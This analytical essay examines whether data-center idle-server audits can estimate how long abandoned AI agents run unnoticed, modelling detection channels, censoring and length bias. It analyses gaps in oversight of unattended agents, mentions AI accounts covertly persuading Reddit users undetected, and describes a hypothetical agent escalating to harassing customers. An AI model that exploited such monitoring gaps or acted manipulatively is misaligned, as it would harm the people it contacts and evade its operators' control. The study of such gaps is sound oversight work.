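# Whether idle-server statistics predict how long abandoned AI agents go unnoticed

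## Idle servers, abandoned agents and what it means to be noticed

A comatose server is a computer in a data center that stays switched on but does no useful work, customarily for at least six months. In *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (2015), Koomey and Taylor applied the word to servers that had delivered no information or computing services for at least that long. In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (2017), they counted a server as comatose if it showed no sign of network, user, connection, memory or processor activity in six months or more. Roughly a quarter to 30 percent of the servers in their samples met the description. They wrote that few companies can identify such machines and many do not know how many servers they have. Anthesis, the consultancy where Taylor worked, reprinted the recollection of an auditor named Nally, who found more than 1,000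 servers that were drawing power but had no identity on the network. Nally thought that only someone walking around with a clipboard would ever have found them.

Companies leave forgotten machines running for months or years, so perhaps they leave forgotten AI agents running for just as long. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps.

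A server that hosts a working agent cannot be comatose in Koomey and Taylor's sense. They divided time into 15-minute intervals and called a server active if it showed activity in at least 5 percent of them. Suppose an agent has a server to itself, wakes once a day and finishes within a quarter of an hour. One of the day's 96 intervals is about 1 percent, so the server would fall into their middle category, "idle", for machines with occasional activity. It would never become comatose, however long ago its owner forgot about it. Some comatose servers in the 2015 sample also never had users, because the companies that bought them had so much spare capacity that they would never use them. Any evidence the audits provide about agents is therefore indirect, and comes from what they show about how badly organizations keep track of what they own.

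### What an agent needs, and how it loses its operator

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the result. A system without this loop is not an agent by that description. Companies often use the word more loosely, and some of the "agents" in surveys and blog posts may be fixed scripts that call a model once.

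To keep running, an agent needs a host (the computer its software runs on), access to a model, credentials for the services it uses, and money to pay for all this. In the research project *Agents of Chaos*, each agent was a long-running service with a human owner, its own virtual machine, persistent storage, an email account and access to a chat server. The model usually runs separately, on the computers of the company that sells access to it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of widely used agent products, found that nearly all of them rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

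If any of these supplies runs out, the agent stops, possibly before anyone has noticed it was running. But the supplies can last a long time. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an audit by Arrakis Security in which 19 percent of agents used keys and tokens that never expired.

The operator is the person or organization that started an agent and could stop it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the word similarly, for whoever builds and deploys the agent and holds the account with the model vendor. An agent can lose its operator in several ways, which differ in what happens to the money and the keys.

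The most ordinary kind of abandoned agent is the forgotten trial. In *Kill your ghost agents*, Domanic describes a team member who builds an agent, uses it for a week or two, finds it not quite good enough and moves on. The agent keeps running on schedule and spending money on model calls. The employer is solvent, the builder still works there, and either could shut the agent down in a minute if they thought of it.

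*When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break or keep running* (Dodds, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineer who built half a dozen automated workflows for a team and then left. The post appears on the blog of a product meant to prevent this problem. One workflow disappears because it was stored in a personal assistant's settings. Another, a report on unreliable software tests, keeps arriving because nobody has wiped the engineer's old machine and the job still uses the engineer's personal access token. Only the second workflow matters here, but the first is a reminder that an agent often stops when its operator leaves.

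A failed company is probably an intermediate case. The staff leave, but cloud contracts and payment cards may stay active until somebody closes the accounts, and a scheduled agent can keep running until then.

The owner's death is the extreme case of abandonment, at least for agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents that hold their own digital wallets and earn the money they spend on computing. If the owner dies or loses the keys, or if the organization that owned the agent dissolves, the program keeps running on money from the wallet, and nothing on the blockchain records the change. The paper is speculative design about a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but it cites one real system, Spore.fun, whose agents have held wallets since 2024. Such an agent may never run out of money,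 whereas an ordinary agent paid for by a dead person's credit card can run only until the bank closes the account.

### Owned on paper, abandoned in practice

An abandoned agent is one that keeps running with no operator directing or checking it. This definition depends on whether anyone is paying attention to the agent, which is hard to tell from a company's records.

Microsoft's documentation for its Entra identity software says that every agent should have a human sponsor who answers for it. When a sponsor leaves the organization, the software reassigns the agent to the sponsor's manager, so the directory still lists a sponsor. But the manager may never have looked at the agent or heard of it. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that without extra notification steps, agents transfer "silently". An agent can therefore have a current, senior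 sponsor listed and still be abandoned.

An agent can also lose its owner while someone still checks its output. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) calls an agent ownerless if the user who created it has left, but a colleague may still be reading that agent's output every morning.

*Control 3.6*, part of a governance framework for agents built on Microsoft's software, uses the broader label "orphaned" for an agent that meets any of five conditions: it has no assigned owner, its owner or sponsor has left, the person who made it has lost their account, its environment no longer exists, or it has been inactive for too long. These conditions are useful because an administrator can check them all automatically. But the inactivity check would miss an agent that is busy every day with nobody watching.

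### Three meanings of "noticed"

In its weakest sense, "noticed" means that somebody sees what the agent does. Even that may not happen, because an agent can leave traces that nobody reads. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) describes a scheduled task that posts to a chat channel that no longer exists. The chat service returns an error, the agent logs it, nobody reads the log, and the task runs again at the next interval. People may also see an action without realizing that an agent took it. Most products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* do not by default tell the people they interact with that they are AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 68 percent of organizations could not clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity.

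In a stronger sense, an abandoned agent is noticed when somebody realizes that nobody is in charge of it. This takes a different kind of evidence, because an attended agent and an abandoned one can behave identically, down to the wording of an email. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent that is assigned to keep customers from cancelling, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates into harassment. The customer can see the harassment but can't tell whether a manager approved it, overlooked it or left the company. Volunteers who looked for stray agents on public websites in September 2026 had the same problem. They could read what the agents had posted but couldn't tell who was running them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

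In the third sense, an agent is noticed when somebody able to stop it learns that it is running unattended. A stranger who correctly guesses that an agent is unattended may have nobody to report it to. How long abandoned agents keep running depends on when this third event happens, so "time to notice" means the time from abandonment until then.

These events need not happen in order. A bookkeeper who queries a monthly charge can discover that an agent is unattended, and get it cancelled, before anyone reads anything the agent wrote.

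### Who is in a position to notice

Chocron and colleagues study how to trace harm back to an account, and they consider five parties: the operator, the agent, the model vendor, the victim, and an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team. A study of how long abandoned agents go unnoticed must also include whoever pays for the agent and whoever hosts it, since either can end its run without knowing what it was for.

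| Observer | What they can see | What they usually cannot see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything, on looking: instructions, logs, outputs, bills | Nothing in principle | The agent |
| Payer (a finance department, a cardholder) | Amounts, dates, the supplier's name | What the agent does | The money, after some delay |
| Host (a cloud company, an IT department) | That the machine is on, its load and traffic, the account | The purpose of the work, whether anyone wants it | The machine |
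| Model provider | The text going into and out of the model, the account | Actions outside the model, the agent's other software | Access to the model |
| Platform (email, code hosting, social media) | Posts, messages and logins on its own service | The model account behind them | The agent's account on that service |
| Recipient of a message | The message | Often, that a machine sent it; who runs it | Nothing, beyond blocking the sender or complaining |

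The operator belongs in the table because an operator who has forgotten an agent may later remember it. For example, a bill in the spring may remind someone of a trial they set up in the autumn.

The model provider sees only what passes through its own systems, though it seems the best-placed outsider because it has a record of what the model read and wrote under a customer's name. The recipient of the agent's actions sees only its outward behavior. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap, in which the party that can see the harm can't name the account responsible, and the provider has no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at once. Their paper proposes planting distinctive text where the agent will read it and asking the provider to search for it. That could identify an agent, but only if somebody already suspects it.

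Administrators inside a company have better tools than outsiders. Microsoft lets them filter sign-in logs for agents, and its risk detection looks for anomalies such as unfamiliar resources, spikes in sign-ins and failed access attempts. An abandoned agent that repeats the same task every night may produce none of these, because its behavior hasn't changed since the operator left. If a key expires, the failed attempts might raise an alert, so an agent could become easier to notice when it can no longer do much.

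An agent can also be only partly stopped. A platform that suspends an agent's email account stops its emails, but the agent may keep trying to send them or continue operating elsewhere.

### When the clock starts and stops

Take an invented agent that sends payment reminders to a company's customers. Its owner last checks it on January 10. The owner leaves the company on March 1 and no one takes over. On April 15 a customer complains of getting the same reminder four times. On June 20 the agent stops. The days between these events depend on where one begins counting:

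| Counting from | To the complaint (April 15) | To the stop (June 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Last check (January 10) | 95 days | 161 days |
| Owner's departure (March 1) | 45 days | 111 days |
| Complaint (April 15) | – | 66 days |

The same history can give anything from 45 to 161 days, a more than 3.5-fold difference, even with no real uncertainty about the facts.

The choice between January and March depends on whether the owner had forgotten the agent. An owner who checked on it once a quarter was still attending to it in February, but if the owner had forgotten it, the agent was already abandoned even though the owner was still in the office. Records will seldom settle this. It is reasonable to count from March 1, when there was certainly no operator left, and to give January 10 as the earliest possible start. The 66 days from complaint to stop are a separate measure of how long the company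 took to respond.

The end date needs the same care, because "stopped in June" can describe several cases. In the first case, the complaint reaches a shared inbox, a clerk apologizes to the customer, and nobody looks into it further. On June 20 an administrator finds the agent, learns that its owner has left and switches it off. Time to notice, counted from the owner's departure, is then 111 days. Running time, the time from abandonment until the agent stops for any reason, is also 111 days. In the second case, the complaint goes straight to an administrator who understands the situation that day but needs two months to get permission to turn the agent off. Time to notice is 45 days, and running time is still 111. In the third case, the agent stops on June 20 because the company's payment card expires, before anyone able to stop it has learned of the problem. Running time is again 111 days,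 but we know only that time to notice would have been longer than that.

The longest of these durations, 161 days, is less than six months, so a server that had been idle for that long would not yet have counted as comatose.

### Who has made the comparison, and why the count depends on it

Writers on corporate computing have compared forgotten agents with older kinds of forgotten software, mostly to warn about cost and security. JumpCloud's *Zombie Agents vs. Static Daemons* contrasts unattended agents with traditional orphaned processes and stresses that an agent's computing costs vary and are often high. RTInsights' *Taming AI Agent Sprawl in Industrial Organizations* advises companies to look back at how they dealt with the spread of virtual machines (simulated computers, many to one physical server) and online software subscriptions. Using such comparisons to estimate how long an abandoned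 agent goes unnoticed would need a separate argument.

The Arrakis study is the closest equivalent to a server audit for agents. According to Pogorelec, it covered thousands of agents in customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 percent had not run in 180. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them, which would explain idle servers equally well. Like a server audit, the study measures inactivity, counting the days since an agent's last recorded run, so it would miss an abandoned agent that ran last night. Pogorelec also notes that some of the inactive agents may be on a monthly or quarterly schedule.

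Surveys suggest that organizations neglect AI agents, but don't show for how long. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that, of 418 IT and security professionals surveyed, 82 percent had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about, and only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells products for this problem, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. An agent unknown to the security team may also have an operator elsewhere in the organization who is monitoring it.

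How long abandoned agents run matters because it largely determines how many are running at any one time. Suppose people abandon 1,000 agents every month. If an abandoned agent runs for two months on average, about 2,000 are running at any time. If it runs for a year, about 12,000 are. These totals depend on running time rather than time unnoticed, so they include agents that someone has noticed but not yet stopped and exclude those that ran out of money before anyone noticed them.

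Nobody can check such a figure by counting agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) observes that laboratory methods can unmask individual agents on the web, but that no deployed system can take a census of them. Estimates therefore rely on assumptions, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) makes the strong assumption that no true "free agents" exist at present, because all AI systems remain under human control. An abandoned agent is hard to classify on these terms. It is not free in the paper's sense, which requires goals of its own and no assigned role, because it is still carrying out the task somebody gave it. But it is under human control only in the sense that somebody could shut it down, and nobody is thinking of doing so.

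## What the idle-server figures say about duration

Until 2015, the usual figure for comatose servers, meaning those doing nothing useful, was an upper limit of 30 percent, given by both the consulting firm McKinsey and the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators. Koomey and Taylor checked this against activity records from individual machines. Their results are still the best evidence on the subject, but they show how many servers were idle at one time. Estimating how long a server stays idle from these results requires several further assumptions.

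### The two audits

The records came from TSO Logic, a company that sells software for finding waste in data centers. Koomey and Taylor's 2015 paper used data on nearly 4,000 physical servers belonging to the company's North American customers in several industries. Thirty percent had been comatose over six months of 2014. The count excluded servers waiting to be set up for a job, so new stock doesn't explain the figure. The method may have missed some abandoned machines, because the software queries servers over the network. Nally's machines, which had no identity on the network, would probably not have responded.

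Koomey and Taylor then applied the 30 percent to a count of 35 million servers worldwide and arrived at about 10 million comatose ones. In doing so they treated TSO Logic's customers as typical, though these were not a random sample. Companies that buy software to find waste may have more waste than most, or they may be unusually careful and so have less.

For the 2017 paper, one of the five original facilities withdrew and seven new ones joined. Koomey, in *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*, gives the enlarged sample as more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines. Some of the physical servers were hypervisors, which host virtual machines, and these had their own comatose share:

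| Machines | Year observed | Comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical servers, original five facilities | 2014 | about 30% |
| Physical servers, the four that stayed | 2014 | 34% |
| Physical servers, the same four a year later | 2015 | 8% |
| Physical servers, seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Virtual machines, all eleven facilities | 2015 | about 30% |
| Hypervisors, all eleven facilities | 2015 | about 10% |

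The "quarter of servers" that people quote from the 2017 paper combines results from two years and does not appear in this table. Across all eleven facilities in 2015, about 20 percent of servers were idle. But the four returning facilities had removed many of their idle machines after seeing the 2014 results, and Koomey and Taylor wanted a figure for companies that had done nothing about the problem. So they combined the 2014 data from the original five facilities with the 2015 data from the seven new ones, which gave 25 percent. That is a sensible choice for a question about neglect, but the figure depends on it.

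TSO Logic took a reading every five minutes, and the activity test combined every three readings into a 15-minute interval. To count as active, a server needed activity in 5 percent of these intervals, or 288 out of 5,760.

The figure of 5,760 quarter-hours amounts to 60 days, whereas six months contain about 17,500. Koomey and Taylor describe the period as six months everywhere else, so the number may be a slip. If it is right, though, the readings showed only that the comatose servers had been silent for two months.

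### Newer figures measure other things

All of these readings are more than ten years old. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and Remove Unused Servers*, a guide from the US government's energy efficiency program, still gives the 2015 result as its main figure.

The large national studies don't replace direct measurement, because they model servers without inspecting them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) puts the average utilization of servers in companies' own data centers at 11 percent in 2014, rising to 20 percent in 2027. Utilization is how hard a server works on average, so a server at 11 percent may do useful work every day. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) kept these assumptions for conventional servers in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* and called for more direct measurement of hardware.

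US government agencies report on their own servers, but the figures are nearly useless here. According to *Data Center Optimization*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, each agency has since 2019 set its own definition of an "underutilized" server and reported only how many it has. The Department of Commerce reported 67 in September 2020, without giving its total number of servers. The Department of Defense considered all its servers fully utilized because it sets them up to meet operational needs.

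Researchers have much better data on cloud computing, but it covers much shorter periods. *Coach* (2025) uses records of more than a million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure service, collected over two weeks in May 2024. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025) reports 30 days of processor and memory use. Both periods are too short for a six-month test.

Several recent industry figures sound like updates of the 30 percent:

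- Nordqvist (2026), in *Why cloud bills can grow faster than companies expect*, reports that 29 percent of cloud spending goes to waste. This is the estimate of 753 survey respondents about money.
- TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* reports average utilization of 5 percent for the specialized chips that run AI. This is low use, and a chip that someone uses for an hour a day has an attentive owner.
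- Energy Central passes on a figure from the International Data Center Authority, that 13 percent of the electricity used by US data centers goes to unused applications that nobody switched off.

The last of these comes closest in meaning, but it is a share of electricity and doesn't show how many machines are involved. According to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, the study behind it drew on data from international bodies, governments, developers and operators, so the 13 percent was probably compiled from existing data rather than by checking machines one by one.

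Where servers are housed has also changed since 2015. Koomey and Taylor studied enterprise data centers, which companies run for themselves. By 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 74 percent of US servers were in shared facilities that rent out space or in giant "hyperscale" centers. Uptime Institute (2026) found that organizations now run more of their computing work in outside facilities and services than in data centers they own. Even if companies' habits haven't changed, the 25 percent figure applies to a shrinking part of the industry.

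### Why a share is not a duration

Suppose an auditor finds 300 idle servers among a company's 1,000. This is the stock, the number idle at one moment. To learn how long a server typically stays idle, the auditor also needs the inflow, the number of servers that become idle each year. If the situation is steady, with about as many servers leaving the idle group as joining it, then

stock = inflow × mean duration.

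If the company abandons 100 servers a year and each stays idle for exactly three years, the auditor will find 300 idle servers, the ones abandoned in the last three years. The auditor would also find 300 if the company abandoned 300 a year and removed each after one year, or abandoned 50 a year and removed each after six. The idle share is 30 percent in all three cases, but the mean duration ranges from one year to six.

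Energy researchers routinely use the same relation. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, manufacturers shipped 2.8 to 3.4 million servers a year to US customers between the mid-2000s and 2016. Multiplying by the laboratory's assumed server lifetime of 4.4 years gives 12 to 15 million installed servers. The laboratory's own figure for 2014, which it gets by adding up shipments year by year, is 14 million. The calculation depends on shipment records. Nobody keeps such records for abandonments, and Koomey and Taylor had no figure for them.

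The 4.4-year server lifespan helps narrow the estimate a little. A company with 1,000 servers that last 4.4 years must replace about 227 a year. If every server eventually falls idle and stays idle until somebody removes it, the inflow is also 227 a year, and 300 idle servers imply a mean idle time of 1.3 years. If only half ever fall idle, the mean is 2.6 years. An inflow of 300 a year would require the company to replace its servers faster or to abandon some of them more than once. An inflow of 50 a year would require abandoned servers to outlast the ordinary replacement cycle, which is possible if nobody knows they are there.

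If companies replaced their servers at the usual rate and abandoned each at most once, a comatose share of 30 percent suggests that abandoned servers sat idle for more than a year on average. This rough lower limit depends mostly on how often companies replace servers. AI agents are software and have no comparable replacement cycle, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

The situation may not have been steady, either. A company that has abandoned 50 servers a year for six years and never removed one also has 300 idle servers, and dividing 300 by 50 gives six years. But those servers have been idle for three years on average, and nobody knows how long they will be idle in total, because none has been removed yet. The situation at the four returning facilities was certainly not steady, because their comatose share fell by three quarters within a year.

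The audits also did not record how long each server had been idle. They classified a server as comatose whether it had been idle for seven months or seven years. They established only that it had been idle for at least the length of the window and was still idle. Statisticians call such a duration censored. Actual durations have to come from other sources, such as older kinds of abandoned software whose start and end dates were recorded.

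### What the six-month window hides

Koomey and Taylor's definition of a comatose server excludes one that someone forgets in January and finds in March. That is reasonable if the aim is to find waste, since a machine idle for a few weeks may be between jobs. But it means the count leaves out the cases in which somebody noticed quickly.

How much this matters depends on how durations vary. A common simple assumption is that they are exponential, meaning that somebody is as likely to find and remove an idle server in one month as in any other, however long it has already been idle. If the mean duration is m months, the fraction of servers still idle t months after their owners abandoned them is exp(−t/m). Adding up the survivors of every age gives the true stock, inflow × m, where the inflow is now per month. An auditor who applies the six-month rule adds up only those older than six months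 and gets

counted stock = inflow × m × exp(−6/m).

The auditor therefore counts a fraction exp(−6/m) of the idle servers. The last column below shows what happens if the window was really 60 days, which replaces the 6 with a 2:

| Mean idle time | Counted with a six-month window | Counted with a 60-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25% | 14% |
| 3 months | 14% | 51% |
| 6 months | 37% | 72% |
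| 1 year | 61% | 85% |
| 3 years | 85% | 95% |

If two companies each abandon 100 servers a month, and one finds its idle servers after a month on average and the other after a year, the first will have about 100 idle servers at any moment and the second about 1,200. An auditor who counts only servers idle for at least six months would find about 730 at the second company and, most likely, none at the first, even though both abandon servers at the same rate.

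The real audits did find many comatose servers, which puts a lower limit on the mean idle duration. If 300 of 1,000 servers pass the six-month test, at least 30 percent of the idle ones must have been idle for more than six months, because there can't be more than 1,000 idle servers. With exponential durations, that requires a mean of at least five months. If the window was only 60 days, a mean of less than two months would be enough. The shortest mean that fits the data therefore varies threefold depending on how the unexplained 5,760 is read.

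The same filter would be a bigger problem in a study of agents. If people usually notice an abandoned agent within a few weeks, a survey that counts only those unattended for six months would miss almost every case.

### Long cases fill the snapshot

Real durations probably vary much more than an exponential curve allows. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* reports virtual machine lifetimes ranging from a few minutes to several years. That range covers all virtual machines, in use or not, but the lifetimes of forgotten ones may well vary as widely.

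In an invented case, people abandon 100 machines a week. Somebody removes 90 of them after one week and the other ten after 104 weeks. At any moment, 90 short cases are running, all from the past week, along with 1,040 long cases, ten from each of the past 104 weeks. The long cases make up 10 percent of abandonments but about 92 percent of what an observer would find.

This is length bias. For the same reason, someone who visits a hospital ward one afternoon will meet mostly long-stay patients, even if most people admitted that month went home the next day.

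In this example, a typical new case of abandonment lasts one week. The mean over all new cases is about 11 weeks, because a few very long ones pull it up. For the machines in the snapshot, the mean is about 96 weeks, counting each case from beginning to end. All three figures are correct, but using one in place of another can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of nearly 100.

The six-month window excludes all the short cases, because none of them lasts that long. An auditor would therefore count 780 machines, every one of them a two-year case. Even someone who used old records to find when each machine lost its owner, and then waited to see when each one stopped, would conclude from careful measurements that abandoned machines last two years, which is wrong for nine abandonments out of ten.

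The mixture also gives some reason to doubt the lower limit of about a year for servers, which assumes that a company abandons each server at most once. If staff often leave servers idle for a week and then use them again, there could be many short episodes that no audit would count, and the average episode could be far shorter than a year.

The snapshot figure is still useful for some purposes, such as cutting a company's electricity bill. The long cases account for 92 percent of the machine-weeks in the example, so a company with that goal should ignore the short ones. But the snapshot figure should not be used to predict what will happen to a machine, or an agent, that somebody loses track of today.

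The Arrakis audit of agents has the same bias because it also covered only what was there over a limited period. The long-inactive agents in its count are mostly ones that people leave enabled for a long time. Agents that somebody set up, abandoned and deleted within a week had little chance of being counted.

### How closely organizations watch their machines

The audits are better evidence about whether anyone was checking for idle servers than about how long the servers sat idle. The most telling case is the four returning facilities, where the comatose share fell from 34 to 8 percent after TSO Logic's software showed managers which servers were idle. There was no comparison group, and some of the facilities added servers during the year, which would also lower the share. But growth alone could explain the fall only if the facilities had more than quadrupled in size. The companies could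 apparently do without most of the idle machines, but until then nobody had produced a list of them.

ENERGY STAR cites a 2010 survey by the Green Grid, an industry group, in which a third of IT managers had never tried to identify unused servers. Thirty-five percent relied on periodically asking application owners whether they still used the applications, which doesn't work once an application has no owner. Another 22 percent relied on monitoring tools that reported very low use, and 9 percent switched a server off and waited to see whether anyone complained.

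The cost of an idle server did not force anyone to look for it, either. ENERGY STAR quotes an Uptime Institute estimate that removing a single server can save $500 a year in energy, $500 in software licenses and $1,500 in maintenance. But those savings are spread over several budgets, and one server's costs are easy to miss among a large company's bills. The bank Barclays removed 5,515 obsolete servers in 2012 alone.

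Some comatose servers stay on even though somebody who could switch them off knows they are idle. *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives two reasons why idle servers stay on: nobody knows they are unused, or nobody wants to risk switching them off. The Green Grid likewise found that staff worried about breaking service agreements and liked to keep spare machines "just in case". Even a perfect record of how long these servers stayed on would therefore measure running time, and the time to notice could be much shorter. The audits give no way to distinguish servers nobody had noticed from those knowingly left on.

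The virtual machines matter most for a comparison with agents because an administrator can delete one with a command, without having to find it in a rack and unplug it. Koomey and Taylor found that about 30 percent of them were comatose, at least as high a share as among the physical servers. The share should have been far lower if companies kept idle servers mainly because removing hardware is a nuisance. The finding supports what Koomey told reporters in 2015, according to TechCentral.ie's *A third of servers in DCs are zombies*, that "It's not a technical issue as much as a management issue." An organization that loses track of virtual machines can presumably lose track of agents too.

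But nobody had a reason to investigate any of these machines. The Green Grid pointed out that ordinary monitoring tools track a server's availability and performance, so they may not show that nobody is using it. A comatose server can pass those checks for years because it does no work that could go wrong and has no users who would complain.

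## How acting in the world changes the chance of being noticed

An agent that emails customers, posts in public or spends money gives people reasons to investigate it, while a comatose server does not. But the agent also looks busy, so companies that look for waste by searching for idle machines may miss it. Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, offers a simple way to weigh these two effects.

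### Adding up the channels

Somebody able to stop an abandoned agent might learn about it from a bill, a complaint, a platform's abuse check, security monitoring or an internal review. Each of these channels has its own hazard, the chance per day that it exposes an agent nobody has noticed yet. The total hazard is the sum:

h(t) = bills + complaints + platform checks + security monitoring + internal reviews.

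The chance that the agent is still unnoticed t days after its abandonment is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the accumulated hazard, meaning h added up over all the days until t. If h stays constant, H(t) is simply h × t and the mean time to notice is 1/h.

The figures below are invented:

| Channel | Hazard per day | Mean time to notice with this channel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | 0.002 | 500 days |
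| Complaints | 0.002 | 500 days |
| Platform abuse checks | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Security monitoring | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Internal reviews | 0.004 | 250 days |
| All five | 0.010 | 100 days |

Each channel alone would take at least 250 days on average to expose this agent, but together they would take an average of 100 days. The chance that the agent stays unnoticed for 180 days is exp(−1.8), or about 17 percent.

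In practice, the hazard is rarely constant. Suppose a company reviews its agents every 90 days, and each review catches an abandoned one half the time. The hazard from reviews is then zero on most days and very high on a few. An abandoned agent waits 45 days on average for its first review. It also gets through one review on average before it is caught, which adds 90 days, so it goes unnoticed for 135 days on average.

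### From an odd message to someone who can stop it

A complaint exposes an agent only after several things have happened in a row, so its hazard is a product:

complaint hazard = acts per day × chance that an act looks odd × chance that someone reports an odd act × chance that the report reaches someone able to stop the agent.

If an agent performs 20 outward acts a day, such as sending emails, and one act in 1,000 leads to an effective report, the hazard is 0.02 per day and the mean time to notice is 50 days. The agent then has about a 3 percent chance of remaining unnoticed for 180 days. If one act in 10,000 leads to an effective report, the mean rises to 500 days and the chance to about 70 percent.

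Small changes in how often an agent's acts look odd and get reported can greatly change its chance of being noticed. If 5 percent of acts look odd, people report 10 percent of those, and 20 percent of the reports reach the right place, then one act in 1,000 leads to a report that gets there. If only 1 percent of acts look odd and people report 5 percent of those, the figure falls to one in 10,000.

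A group of abandoned agents will probably contain both kinds. If half go unnoticed for a mean of 50 days and half for a mean of 500, about 36 percent of the group will still be unnoticed after 180 days, and 96 percent of those will be from the 500-day half. The group's hazard therefore falls over time, even though each agent's hazard stays constant.

The product also assumes that each act has an independent chance of being noticed, which is too simple. A customer who ignored three reminders may well ignore the fourth, or may lose patience after so many. If a clerk investigates only after the third complaint, the 50-day estimate rises to 150 days.

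#### How often people object

The best evidence on the first two links comes from an experiment that many people consider unethical. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an abstract by a team at the University of Zurich, describes AI-powered accounts that argued with people on a Reddit debate forum of almost 4 million users. It reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, and that no user raised the concern that AI might have written them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments in about four months, or roughly 15 a day.

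When something happens zero times in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate at about 3/n. For 1,061 posts, that is about one in 350. The limit applies to the first two links together, because a user who was suspicious but kept quiet would not be counted. Effective report rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 are both well below this limit.

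The experiment is an imperfect guide to abandoned agents. A researcher reviewed every comment, so the worst mistakes presumably never appeared. An unreviewed agent that sent the same message four times would surely have drawn more attention. But to notice anything, users in the experiment only had to suspect that a machine was writing, which is easier than suspecting that nobody was supervising it.

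People often don't complain even when they have lost money. In surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), fraud victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45 percent of cases (Anderson, 2021, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*). The share of losses reported to the authorities may be much smaller. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, which is between 3 and 24 percent of the $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion that the FTC estimates they actually lost (ConsumerAffairs, *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*). An unwanted email from an abandoned agent takes its recipient a few seconds to deal with, so the share of people who report it is probably lower still.

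#### Where the reports go

Many reports about an agent's actions go to software. Google's *Email sender guidelines* advise senders to keep the share of messages that Gmail users report as spam below 0.1 percent, and never to let it reach 0.3 percent. An agent sending 20 emails a day at the 0.1 percent limit would get one spam report every 50 days. But senders see their spam rate on a Google dashboard, which nobody checks for an abandoned agent. If the reports continue, Gmail becomes more likely to file later messages as spam, where fewer people will read them.

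Something similar happened on Reddit, where automated filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts used in an AI persuasion experiment, according to *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, an article from the news site 404 Media. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without announcing it. The filters were much better than users at catching the accounts, but an abandoned agent could keep posting after a shadowban, and other users wouldn't complain about posts they couldn't see. A platform check can therefore make complaints less likely without exposing the agent to anyone who could stop it.

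A person who receives a report may still not act on it. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) report that response and repair rates averaged 20 to 30 percent in earlier studies of warnings about website vulnerabilities. To find out why, they interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. Most of the companies handled such warnings routinely and removed phishing pages or malware themselves. But they regarded the security of a customer's website as the customer's job, and low hosting fees gave them little reason to do more. This division of labor works badly for an abandoned agent, because the customer is the person who abandoned it.

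As a rough estimate, if people report 45 percent of odd acts and 30 percent of reports succeed, one act in 135 must look odd to produce one effective report per 1,000 acts. With 3 percent reporting and 20 percent success, one act in six must look odd. Fraud and website flaws are more serious than most of what an abandoned agent does, so the second case is probably closer for an agent that sends ordinary, harmless messages.

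### Tracing an agent to its operator

Recipients currently can't usually tell whose agent has contacted them, which makes it harder to alert the owner. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website can use to verify them, and six send traffic that resembles a person using the Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, and its signature verifies which product sent the request but doesn't identify the customer who started the agent.

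Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law recognizes. For example, an internet phone call from an agent could carry the identity of whoever controls the agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should have to tell the platforms they use who they are and who authorized them, although proof of authorization could sometimes replace the person's name.

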